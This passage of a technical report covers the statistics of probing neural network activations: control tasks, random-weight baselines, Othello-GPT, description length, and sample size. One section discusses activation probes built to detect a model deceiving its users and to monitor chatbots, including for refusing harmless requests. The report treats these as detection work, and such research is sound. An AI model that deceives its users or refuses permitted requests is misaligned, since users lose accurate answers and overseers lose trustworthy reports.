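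No network can have learned these assignments in advance, because they did not exist when it was trained. The probe can still predict them in new sentences, but only by working out from the activations which word it is looking at and remembering that word's tag. Accuracy on the control task therefore measures how much the probe can memorise from this representation. Its maximum is roughly the fraction of words in the test sentences that also occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

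selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take the context of a word into account. As a baseline, they also put ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained network. The control accuracies for the untrained network and for layer 2 follow from the other two columns:

| Representation | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
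|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | One hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | One hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On layer 1 of ELMo, adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raised its accuracy on part-of-speech tagging by only 0.1 points, to 97.3%, but raised its accuracy on meaningless tags by more than 21 points. The larger probe's high accuracy is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech, since the probe could learn tags that ELMo cannot encode nearly as well. The linear probe also memorised many of the meaningless tags, though fewer than the larger probe did.

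The effect was stronger on a harder task, where the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word always had the same target, which was either itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe with one hidden layer was 92.3% accurate on the real task and 93.0% accurate on the control, so its selectivity was negative.

Hewitt and Liang looked for ways to make probes memorise less. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the tagging control from 92.8% to 80.6% and left accuracy on the real task at 97.2%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not help with tagging, although it was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time.

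Earlier studies had found that layer 1 predicts parts of speech better than layer 2, and the accuracies in the table agree, though the difference is only 0.6 points for the linear probe. Layer 2, however, has the higher selectivity, by 5.4 points. Layer 1 is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify the word there, and the word is a strong clue to its part of speech. Layer 2 may therefore represent parts of speech at least as well, while making the word itself harder to identify. Hewitt writes in a blog post about the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, that the result does not confirm this explanation and "merely reopens the question".

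That caution is justified, because selectivity measures how much a probe could memorise, not how much it did memorise on the real task. Pimentel and colleagues object that maximising selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also point out that the control task removes ambiguity. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so a lookup table is the ideal solution. These are good reasons not to choose a probe by selectivity alone, but a claim still can't rest on a probe's high accuracy when the same probe does almost as well on random tags.

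### The same architecture with random weights

The architecture alone may be enough for a probe to reach a low loss, as Alain and Bengio showed with an untrained digit classifier. To rule this out, the researcher trains new probes on the activations of a network with the same architecture but random weights.

In recent language models, controls that use random networks usually score well above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) measured how well individual dimensions of a model's activations detect various features. The average score was 0.80 for Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 for a copy with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.84 and 0.68. The paper attributes the random copies' scores to similarities between word embeddings, which remain after multiplication by random matrices. It used only one random seed, so its results don't show how much these scores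 vary between random networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of regions they tested. The paper's test uses the permutation-test formula, but the B comparison runs come from randomised networks instead of shuffled labels. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for the paper's 100.

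This limit matters when a researcher tests many layers. To keep the overall risk of a false positive below 5% across 12 layers, the standard Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12 ≈ 0.004 for each layer. Reaching that threshold takes at least 239 random networks, so 100 are too few.

The paper applied the test to three tasks, with very different results.

For **sentiment**, linear probes predicted whether a film review was positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over the words. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the 100 random networks, though the gap widened in the later layers. This does not show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, because the probes had so little data that they might well have missed a real difference. Each was trained on 900 of the experiment's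 1,000 sentences and had nearly as many weights as training examples, since BERT's vectors have 768 entries.

For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and their lead over those networks was much smaller than their lead over always guessing the most common tag. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word embeddings and passes through random layers almost as well as through trained ones.

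For **geography**, the paper used Gurnee and Tegmark's world-places data and a small language model, Pythia-160m. This time it kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R squared of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers kept it higher. In the final layers, the trained model's advantage was about 25 times the typical variation among the random networks (its Z-score).

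The geography result is clear evidence that the trained layers do something useful with the embeddings. It is weaker evidence that they contain a map, because Garg reached 0.61 on the same places from spelling alone, though with a different test split and a wider choice of probes. A Z-score measures how reliably two results differ. It is very large here mainly because the random networks' results vary so little, and the difference in R squared is modest.

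### The context-only hypothesis

Even when a representation passes all these controls, a probe may still be computing the answer itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to predict a neighboring word from BERT's activations for one word. With 8,282 possible answers, the probes predicted the following word correctly 62.3% of the time in BERT's third layer and the preceding word 51.2% of the time in its second. In the layer before any context enters, accuracy was at most about 12%.

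This undermines a common argument for probing one word at a time, which is that a probe with access to a single vector cannot analyse the sentence, so any grammar it finds must already be there. If the vector encodes the neighbouring words, the probe can do some of the analysis itself. For example, a word between "the" and "barked" is probably a noun, and a probe can learn that rule from its training labels. Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis is that the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words.

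Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that none of the usual controls rules out the possibility that a probe uses neighbouring words stored in the activations rather than grammar. Control tasks measure only how well the probe memorises single words, and word embeddings contain no information about neighbouring words. Random networks do mix in some context, but a trained network may store the neighbours in a more convenient form without analysing them. A partial check is to give the same probe the embeddings of the neighbouring words directly. If its loss is then as low as on the activations, the result gives no reason to claim that the network represents grammar. If its loss is higher, the network has at least made the context easier to use, although Kunz and Kuhlmann are right that this could reflect better compression rather than grammatical structure.

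### Whether to use the strongest probe or the simplest

Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues replied that, in terms of information, there is no difference. They treat probing as estimating mutual information, and a lower loss gives a tighter bound on it, so they recommend using the best probe one can train, however complicated it is.

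They then apply the data processing inequality, the theorem that no calculation can add information about a label to its input. A network's activations therefore cannot hold more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers, one could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so they hold exactly as much information as the sentence.

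The mathematics is correct, but total information is useless for learning about networks because it would be the same for BERT, for a random network that keeps sentences distinct, and for the text itself. We can know this without training a probe. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and write that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations". Hewitt's blog post similarly argues that a camera hasn't learned to classify images just because someone can train a classifier on its photographs.

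Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment also shows that real probes do not measure total information. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech as word embeddings do, because the activations determine which word they belong to. Yet BERT scored worse than word embeddings in several languages, even though the researchers trained 50 probes for every estimate and kept the best. They attribute this to limited training data. So even the strongest available probes were measuring how easily a probe can learn to extract the part-of-speech tags, and the researchers end their paper by urging others to study ease of extraction directly.

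Defenders of simple probes argue that when a linear probe succeeds, the concept is available in a form that takes little further computation to use. The network's later layers could use the same direction, because they also begin by multiplying the activations by a matrix.

Even a simple probe may still have learned the task itself. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer got 71% of random tags right. Kunz and Kuhlmann add that nobody has proved, for any particular task, that a given probe with a given amount of data is too weak to learn it.

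They also tested the argument's prediction that, if BERT's middle layers hold grammatical relations in an easily accessible form, their advantage over plain word embeddings should grow as the probe gets weaker. The advantage did not grow. When probes predicted the type of relation between two words, the embeddings did better with up to 1,024 training examples, and BERT's sixth layer did better only with more. When the probes had very few hidden units, the two were almost equal. The weakest probes seem to learn the easiest clues first, such as that "the" is nearly always a determiner, and these clues are clearest in the embeddings.

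Results from heavily restricted probes can also depend on the length of the vectors. ELMo's word embeddings are half as long as its first-layer vectors, and they did worse than the first layer at every amount of training data. When Kunz and Kuhlmann doubled the length of the embeddings by repeating each vector, which adds no information, the embeddings beat the first layer with up to about 2,000 training examples.

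Both arguments fail as general rules, and the two camps differ less in practice than they seem to. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between what the representation encodes and what the probe learns. But they also show that choosing probes by control tasks has the same error as choosing them by Pimentel and colleagues' comparison with word embeddings, apart from terms that do not affect the choice. In their experiments, the two methods largely agreed.

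The right probe capacity depends on the claim. A linear probe is the only appropriate test of whether a concept is linearly decodable, but only a strong probe trained on ample data can provide evidence that a layer lacks some information. In either case, the loss should be compared with the same probe's loss on the controls, since a more flexible probe lowers both losses. It also helps to plot the loss for a range of probe sizes, as Kunz and Kuhlmann recommend, or to measure description length, which quantifies how hard the labels are to learn.

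### Why a high loss does not show absence: Othello-GPT

*Excess Separability* (2026) states the consensus that a linear probe's failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network. The best-known example of a misleading failure comes from the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line.

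Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it each game only as a list of squares, with no information about the rules or the board. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. To test whether it tracked the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always predicting "empty" gives an error rate of about 50%.

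Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later probed the same network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These are the lowest error rates that the two studies found in any layer:

| Labels | Probe | Random network | Trained network |
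|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Black, white, empty | One hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | no reliable figure | 0.4% |

Linear probes trained on colour labels did only 6 points better on the trained network than on a random one. That small gap could be mistaken for evidence that the network had learned almost nothing about the board. Li and colleagues then tried probes with a hidden layer, which had an error rate of 1.7%, and inferred that the network represented the board nonlinearly. The third row shows that the representation was linear, but for a slightly different concept from the one they had labelled.

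Arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose the activations contain a number m, which is +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose they also contain a number t, which is +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. A linear probe can only add multiples of m and t, and no such sum equals their product, but a probe with a hidden layer can calculate it. A linear probe can predict the labels "mine" and "yours" from m alone.

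The case supports both sides of the capacity dispute. The flexible probe showed that the information was there, but the linear probe did much worse because the network did not store colour in an easily readable form. When a flexible probe does far better than a linear one, the researcher should consider whether the network uses a related concept that would make better labels.

The figure missing from the table is Nanda and colleagues' result for a linear probe on a random network. They report that it was right only 34 to 37% of the time, about as often as picking one of the three labels at random. Naming the most common state of each square at each point in the game would have been right 61.8% of the time, and probes on Li and colleagues' random networks were right over 70% of the time, so Nanda and colleagues' control probe was probably not fitted properly. A badly trained control makes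 any result look more impressive than it is, so researchers need to tune the control as carefully as the probe on the trained network.

Garg also applied the raw-input test to this example. A probe given who had placed each disc, but not which discs had since been flipped, was 80% accurate on colour. The linear colour probe was only 74% accurate in the same experiment, so its result can be explained without a board representation. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap between the corresponding raw-input baseline and perfect accuracy, so it must have had access to the effects of the flips. Garg's nonlinear colour probe closed only 45% of the gap, but it had much less training data than the original. The 1.7% error rate that Li and colleagues reported for the original would correspond to about 90%.

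Othello-GPT also uses the board that the probes found. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to change the owner of a disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 when the activations were left alone. Some networks have a decodable board but don't use it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a one-layer version of the network chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger versions. But altering the board in its activations showed that the one-layer network did not use this information to choose its moves.

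## How sample size changes what a loss means

Controls are informative only if the probes have enough data, and the BERT sentiment probes in the previous section probably had too little. Whether a dataset is large enough depends on three numbers: the training size (how many examples the probe learns from), the test size (how many examples are used to measure its loss), and the number of independent sources (the templates, topics or people the examples come from). For example, a program can generate 8,000 sentences by filling in 20 templates with different words, but a probe that does well on all 20 templates may fail on a new one.

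### Fitting labels that mean nothing

With too few training examples, a linear probe can reach a training loss of almost zero on any labels. If the activations have d entries, the probe has d weights and a constant, so training can adjust d + 1 numbers. Requiring a score of +1 for every example with the concept and −1 for every example without it gives one linear equation per example, w·hᵢ + b = ±1. If there are at most d + 1 examples and they are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space), these equations have a solution whatever the labels are. Training can then multiply w and b by a large number, which pushes the predicted probability of each correct label towards 1 and the cross-entropy towards zero.

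When d = 2, a straight line can separate the three corners of a triangle by label, however someone labels them. But if opposite corners of a square share a label, no line puts the two labels on different sides. In every dimension d, any d + 2 points have at least one labelling that a linear probe cannot fit.

But most labellings are still separable well beyond d + 2 points. For n points in general position with random yes-or-no labels, the probability that a linear probe can separate them equals the probability of at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For activations with d = 4,096 entries, a common size in language models, this probability is about 98% at 8,000 examples. It falls to one half at 2(d + 1) = 8,194 examples and is practically zero at 9,000. So if a linear probe on these activations classifies all 8,000 of its training examples correctly, that is almost no evidence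 that the activations contain the concept.

Probes for quantities have the same problem. Suppose the labels are pure noise and the researcher uses ordinary least squares, which finds the weights with the smallest squared error on the training set. After subtraction of their mean, the n labels form a vector that can vary in n − 1 independent directions. The probe can match this vector in d of those directions, one for each entry of the activations. Noise has the same expected squared length in every direction, so the expected share of the variance that the probe explains on its training data is

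E[R²] = d / (n − 1)

With d = 4,096 and n = 8,000, the expected training R squared is 4,096 / 7,999 ≈ 0.51, so the probe seems to explain half of the variation in labels that have nothing to do with the activations. On new data it would do worse than guessing the mean. If the activations follow a normal distribution, its expected squared error on new data is about 2.05 times the null loss, which corresponds to an R squared of about −1.05.

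Real probes usually fit less noise than this, because activations vary mostly in fewer than d directions and researchers often penalise large weights. Researchers can tell how much noise a probe still fits only by testing it on held-out data. That noise also makes the probe's individual weights unreliable.

### The loss-data curve

The test loss also depends on the training size, because a few examples are not enough to learn good probe weights. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes this dependence with the loss-data curve. The curve plots L(n), the expected loss on new examples for a probe trained on n examples, averaged over possible training sets of that size. Researchers can estimate it by training probes on random subsets of the data of several sizes and plotting their test losses.

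The curve of test loss against sample size can start above the null loss, since a probe trained on ten examples may be confidently wrong. It then normally falls and levels off at the lowest loss that this kind of probe can reach from these activations. The usable information is the null loss minus this lowest loss. A paper's test loss is a single point on the curve. If the curve is still falling there, subtracting that test loss from the null loss underestimates the usable information by an unknown amount.

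The loss curves of two representations can also cross, so which one is better depends on the training size. Whitney and colleagues construct an extreme case. The input is a string of d bits, and the label says whether a fixed, hidden selection of those bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the label, flipped with a small probability, say 10%. A probe on it reaches 90% accuracy after very few examples and never improves. The other representation is the original string. A suitable learning algorithm does no better than chance on it at first, but once it has d independent examples, it can work out the hidden selection exactly and makes no more mistakes.

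They found crossings in real data too. They trained probes to recognise handwritten digits from three representations: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on photographs of objects, and the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network trained here to rebuild the digits. With 60 training examples, the autoencoder's code gave the lowest loss, 0.70 nats, compared with 0.88 for the photograph network. With 31,936 examples, the code gave the highest loss, 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the photograph network and 0.10 for the pixels.

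### Description length: adding up the losses

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that uses the whole curve. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same probe, they could encode each label in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives to that label. The total code length would then equal the probe's total cross-entropy in bits.

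Bob does not have the probe, though, and a large probe that had memorised every label would make the labels almost free to send. The cost of communicating the probe must therefore count as well. The online code includes it without sending any weights. Alice and Bob first agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting point and the training procedure. They then proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at a cost of log₂ K bits each if there are K classes.
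2. Alice and Bob each train the probe on the labels sent so far, and so obtain identical probes.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block of labels.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has all the labels.

The total cost is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Each block is new to the probe that encodes it, so the cost per label is a test loss at that training size. If Alice and Bob retrained after every label, the expected total would be L(0) + L(1) + … + L(n − 1), which is the area under the loss-data curve. Voita and Titov end their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data, so the calculation takes only ten probes.

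Here is an invented example with 1,600 labels and two equally common classes:

| Labels sent | Probe's training size | Loss per label, A (bits) | Cost, A | Loss per label, B (bits) | Cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no probe | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.80 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.30 | 120 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.20 | 160 | 0.20 | 160 |
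| Total | | | 560 | | 715 |

Probes on representations A and B end with the same loss, so the final loss alone doesn't distinguish the two representations. A has the shorter description length because a probe learns the concept from A with fewer examples.

The variational code sends the probe's weights explicitly. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution, because a weight that does not need to be exact takes fewer bits to send. Its length is

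L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

where θ stands for the weights, α is a distribution over them that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution that training arrives at. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β has moved from α and is the cost of the probe. The second is the expected cost of the labels. Training minimises the sum. Voita and Titov chose an α that favours removing whole units, so training also reveals how large a probe the task needs.

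### Real labels against random ones

Voita and Titov tried both codes on Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word has a fixed random part-of-speech tag. They again used ELMo, with a probe of two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 is ELMo's word embeddings, and the code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real | Online code, random | Variational code, real | Variational code, random |
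|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A random tag depends only on the word, which the embedding identifies, while a real tag can depend on the rest of the sentence. But the random tags took almost twice as many bits to send, because the probe had to learn each word's random tag separately, whereas it could guess the real tag of an unfamiliar word from similar words. Training also shrank the probe's two hidden layers less for the random tags, to 214 and 137 units, compared with 33 and 49 for the real tags.

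Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was no higher for the real tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

This is good evidence that description length separates regular labels from arbitrary ones. It does not show that training ELMo created the regularity, so Voita and Titov also tested a version of ELMo with trained word embeddings but random weights in the layers above. On another part-of-speech dataset, the online code was 462,000 bits long with the embeddings, 294,000 with the random first layer and 192,000 with the trained first layer. They conclude that random layers gain less than half as much from context as trained layers do. That holds for this code when comparing compression ratios, but relative to the embeddings, the random layer saved 62% as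 many bits as the trained one. Much of the saving thus comes from mixing in neighbouring words, which random layers also do.

The variational and online codes usually agree. But on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly longer for ELMo's trained second layer than for the random one (56,800 bits against 54,300), while the online code was clearly shorter (55,000 against 65,000). A small difference under one code is therefore weak evidence.

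### Why description length depends on the dataset

Whitney and colleagues object that description length measures a dataset of a particular size rather than the representation. Suppose the invented example had another 1,600 labels and the loss stayed at 0.20. Both codes would grow by 320 bits, A's to 880 and B's to 1,035. B's code would then be 18% longer than A's instead of 28%, although the representations would be the same. If the loss levels off above zero, the code keeps growing as labels are added.

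Sample size can also change how representations rank. On part-of-speech tagging with 461 examples, Whitney and colleagues found that ELMo's layer 0 had the shortest description length, at 885 nats, compared with 1,009 for layer 1. With 474,838 examples, layer 0 had the longest, at 92,403 nats, and layer 1 had the shortest, at 52,649.

They propose that the researcher should fix a target loss ε instead of a dataset size, and offer two measures of how hard it is to reach:

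- Surplus description length = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε), the area between the curve and the target
- ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

With ε = 0.30 bits in the invented example, the surplus is 160 bits for A and 315 bits for B. The additional 1,600 labels don't change either figure because the loss on them is below the target. Among the training sizes in the table, A first reaches the target at 400 and B at 800.

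For the handwritten digits, with a target of 0.1 nats, Whitney and colleagues obtained these results:

| Representation | Description length, 60 examples | Description length, 31,936 examples | Surplus description length | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph network | 123 | 2,165 | 261 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 147 | 5,002 | 1,837 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | 94 | 4,898 | more than 1,705 | more than 31,936 |

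The last two columns use the full dataset. With 60 examples, no representation reached the target, so both new measures gave only lower bounds. This is an advantage over description length, which ranked the autoencoder first on the same data without any sign that the ranking was premature.

The new measures still depend on the choice of ε, the target loss. At a target of 0.8 nats, the autoencoder's code would need at most 60 examples and the photograph network more than 60, which would reverse their order. The researcher has to justify ε, but that is easier than justifying whatever dataset size was available. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε to the loss of a large model trained on the raw input, or to the performance that an application requires. For judging decodability, a natural choice is a fixed fraction of the null loss, such as half. Both measures also depend on the kind of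 probe and how the researcher trains it.

### How much data different concepts need

Comparing two concepts at the same training size can be misleading, because probes learn some concepts more quickly than others. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how quickly probes learn three properties that a company might monitor in a chatbot: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each probe trained on between 10 and 590 conversations written by language models. The test conversations came from 14 other collections, four to six for each concept.

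The study reports AUROC, so its curves rise with more data, and miscalibration does not affect them. Checkervarty fitted each curve with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where L is the starting level, U is the level that the curve approaches and k is its steepness. The half-gain size m is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its total improvement. Its median was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following.

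These differences are large enough to mislead. Probes trained on 80 conversations written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the generators, had an average AUROC on Gemma-3-27B-IT of 0.91 for high-stakes situations and 0.72 for instruction following. With 590 conversations, both averages were 0.93, so the lower score didn't show that Gemma represents instruction following poorly. Probes trained on conversations from the test collections themselves reached about 0.98 for all three concepts, so the activations did contain the information.

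One might suppose that instruction following is simply harder to learn. To test this, Checkervarty sorted the examples into kinds, one for each test collection. For instruction following, the kinds include refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document that the user supplied, and answering an earlier question again. Some probes learned only from the kind they would face in the test, and others from a mixture of all kinds. A further test trained a probe on one kind and measured its AUROC on the others, which is the transfer score below. These are medians from a separate set of training runs:

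| Concept | Half-gain size, same kind only | Half-gain size, mixture | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 | 8 | 0.98 |
| Harmful | 7 | 18 | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | 11 | 117 | 0.80 |

When the examples are all of one kind, a probe learns each of the three concepts from about ten of them. The difference arises because examples of one kind of instruction failure teach a probe little about the other kinds, so only a fraction of a mixed dataset helps with any given test. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in half-gain size, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this lack of transfer. In a repeat with real conversations, the share was 66% and the concepts came in the same order.

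The transfer score T can also help plan the size of a dataset. Checkervarty estimates that a mixture of K kinds needs 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) times as many examples as a single kind. This multiplier is 1 when transfer is perfect and K when transfer is at chance. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 12 of the 14 collections of real conversations, but only 8 of the 13 generated sets.

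A probe that transfers poorly, and so needs separate examples of every kind of instruction failure, may be combining several narrow detectors rather than reading one general concept. The study does not settle this, because the directions that best represented the different kinds of each concept were nearly perpendicular in all three cases, including high-stakes situations, where transfer was almost perfect.

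The evidence for a general rule is still limited. It covers only three concepts, and for a third of the curves that showed any real gain, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten. The order of the concepts is more reliable than the size estimates, since it held with four language models and four generators.

### Training on a handful of positive examples

Researchers may have thousands of ordinary examples but only a few of a rare behaviour, such as a model deceiving its users. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether the ordinary examples help. They trained several kinds of probe to detect spam emails and dishonest answers, using either equal numbers of positive and negative examples or a few positives with many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

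With 1 to 10 positive examples, adding more negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were only 0.000 and 0.007. Negatives help because the probe has to learn what ordinary activations look like as well as what distinguishes the positives. Adding synthetic spam emails written by another language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but too many synthetic emails made the probes worse.

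The title claims more than the experiments support. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and the researchers kept only emails that the model classified correctly. They probed one layer in each model. When they tested the spam probes on text messages, the additional negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 in the range of 1 to 10 positives but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 0.031. The results show that additional negatives can improve a probe trained on few positives when the test data resemble the training data, but not that such a probe would detect a new kind of misbehaviour.

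Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure how well their probes worked because they had held out many more positive examples for testing. Someone with only three examples of deception could train a probe on all three but would have none left to test it.

### How precise a test loss is

The test loss is an average over a sample, so it would change if the researcher drew other test examples. Its standard error is

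SE = s / √n

where n is the test size and s is the standard deviation of the losses on individual examples. The average plus or minus about two standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval. In the four-sentence example near the start of the report, the losses were 0.105, 0.223, 0.511 and 1.204. Their standard deviation is 0.49, so the average of 0.511 has a standard error of 0.25, and four sentences cannot distinguish it from the null loss of 0.693.

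Suppose the per-example losses of the probe with a mean loss of 0.20 and a null loss of 0.325 have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 25 test examples, the standard error is 0.10 and the interval runs from about 0 to 0.40, which includes the null loss. With 100 examples, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.30, and with 2,500 it runs from 0.18 to 0.22. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. The standard error formula is least reliable for small tests of rare concepts. If the concept is present in 10% of cases, 100 examples contain only about ten positives, and one confident mistake among them can noticeably change the average.

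To compare a probe with a control, the researcher should test both on the same examples, subtract one loss from the other for each example, and calculate the standard error of these differences. Examples that are hard for one probe are usually hard for the other, so subtracting removes much of the variation. If both sets of losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference on 100 examples is 0.022. If each probe had its own test set of 100 examples, the standard error would be 0.071.

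None of these figures includes the variation from training the probe. Voita and Titov found that a probe on ELMo's layer 1 was more accurate than one on layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) but less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%). Measuring this variation requires training the probe several times, ideally on different samples of the training data.

### Many examples from few sources

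The standard error formula assumes that the examples are independent. Sentences from the same template, or messages from the same person, tend to be easy or hard together. Suppose each source supplies m examples, and the losses of any two examples from the same source have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a source's average loss then includes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

(m s² + m(m − 1) ρ s²) / m² = (s² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

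The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the test size by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would provide the same precision.

If a test set has 2,000 sentences, 100 from each of 20 templates, and losses within a template have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. The effective sample size is then about 96, and the true standard error is 4.6 times what the simple formula gives. With 20 templates, the effective sample size can never exceed 20 / 0.2 = 100, so adding sentences to the same templates barely helps, but adding templates does. Even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce the effective sample size of the 2,000 sentences to about 336.

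The training and test sets should also share no templates. Otherwise the test loss measures performance on new sentences from familiar templates and gives little evidence about performance on new templates.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how to handle clustered data. Sion tested whether a language model about to choose between two routes represents what lies along the route it will reject. A program described small networks of connected states in text, with rewards at the ends, and Gemma-4-31B chose one of two first steps. Sion then used a probe to try to identify a state on the rejected route from the activations just before the answer. The program made 16 variants of each network, and Sion kept all 16 in the same data split. Sion calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling whole groups of variants rather than single examples.

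Dependence between results can also change the success rate expected by chance. In a later experiment, Sion built pairs of networks in which the correct answer switched from one candidate to the other. The original plan counted a pair as a success if the probe was right on both networks, and assumed a 25% chance of this, as if the two answers were independent. But a probe that has no information about the correct answer and always gives opposite answers for the two networks will get both right half of the time. In simulations, such a probe passed the original test every time. Sion therefore scored each network separately against a 50% chance and treated each group of variants as one unit, which reduced the false positive rate to the intended 2.5% or slightly below.

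### Choosing a dataset size in advance

Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. To detect a difference of Δ between two losses with a power of 0.8 at the 5% significance level, the test set needs about

n ≈ 7.85 s² / Δ²

examples, where s is the standard deviation of the differences on individual examples. If s is 0.4 nats and the smallest difference of interest is 0.02 nats, that is 3,140 examples. Clustered data need this number times the design effect.

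Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a way to choose the training size from a small pilot study. The researcher runs the two probes to be compared and records their scores, R₁ and R₂. A generalisation bound from learning theory then limits how far a trained probe's score is likely to be from the best possible score of its kind. Zhu and colleagues set this limit to half the observed gap, so that sampling error should not reverse the order of the two probes. Solving for the training size gives

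n = 8 ln(2|F| / δ) / (R₁ − R₂)²

where |F| is the number of different probes that the computer could represent and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. They check the result by drawing many samples from the test data and counting how often McNemar's test finds a significant difference. This test uses only the examples that one probe classifies correctly and the other does not.

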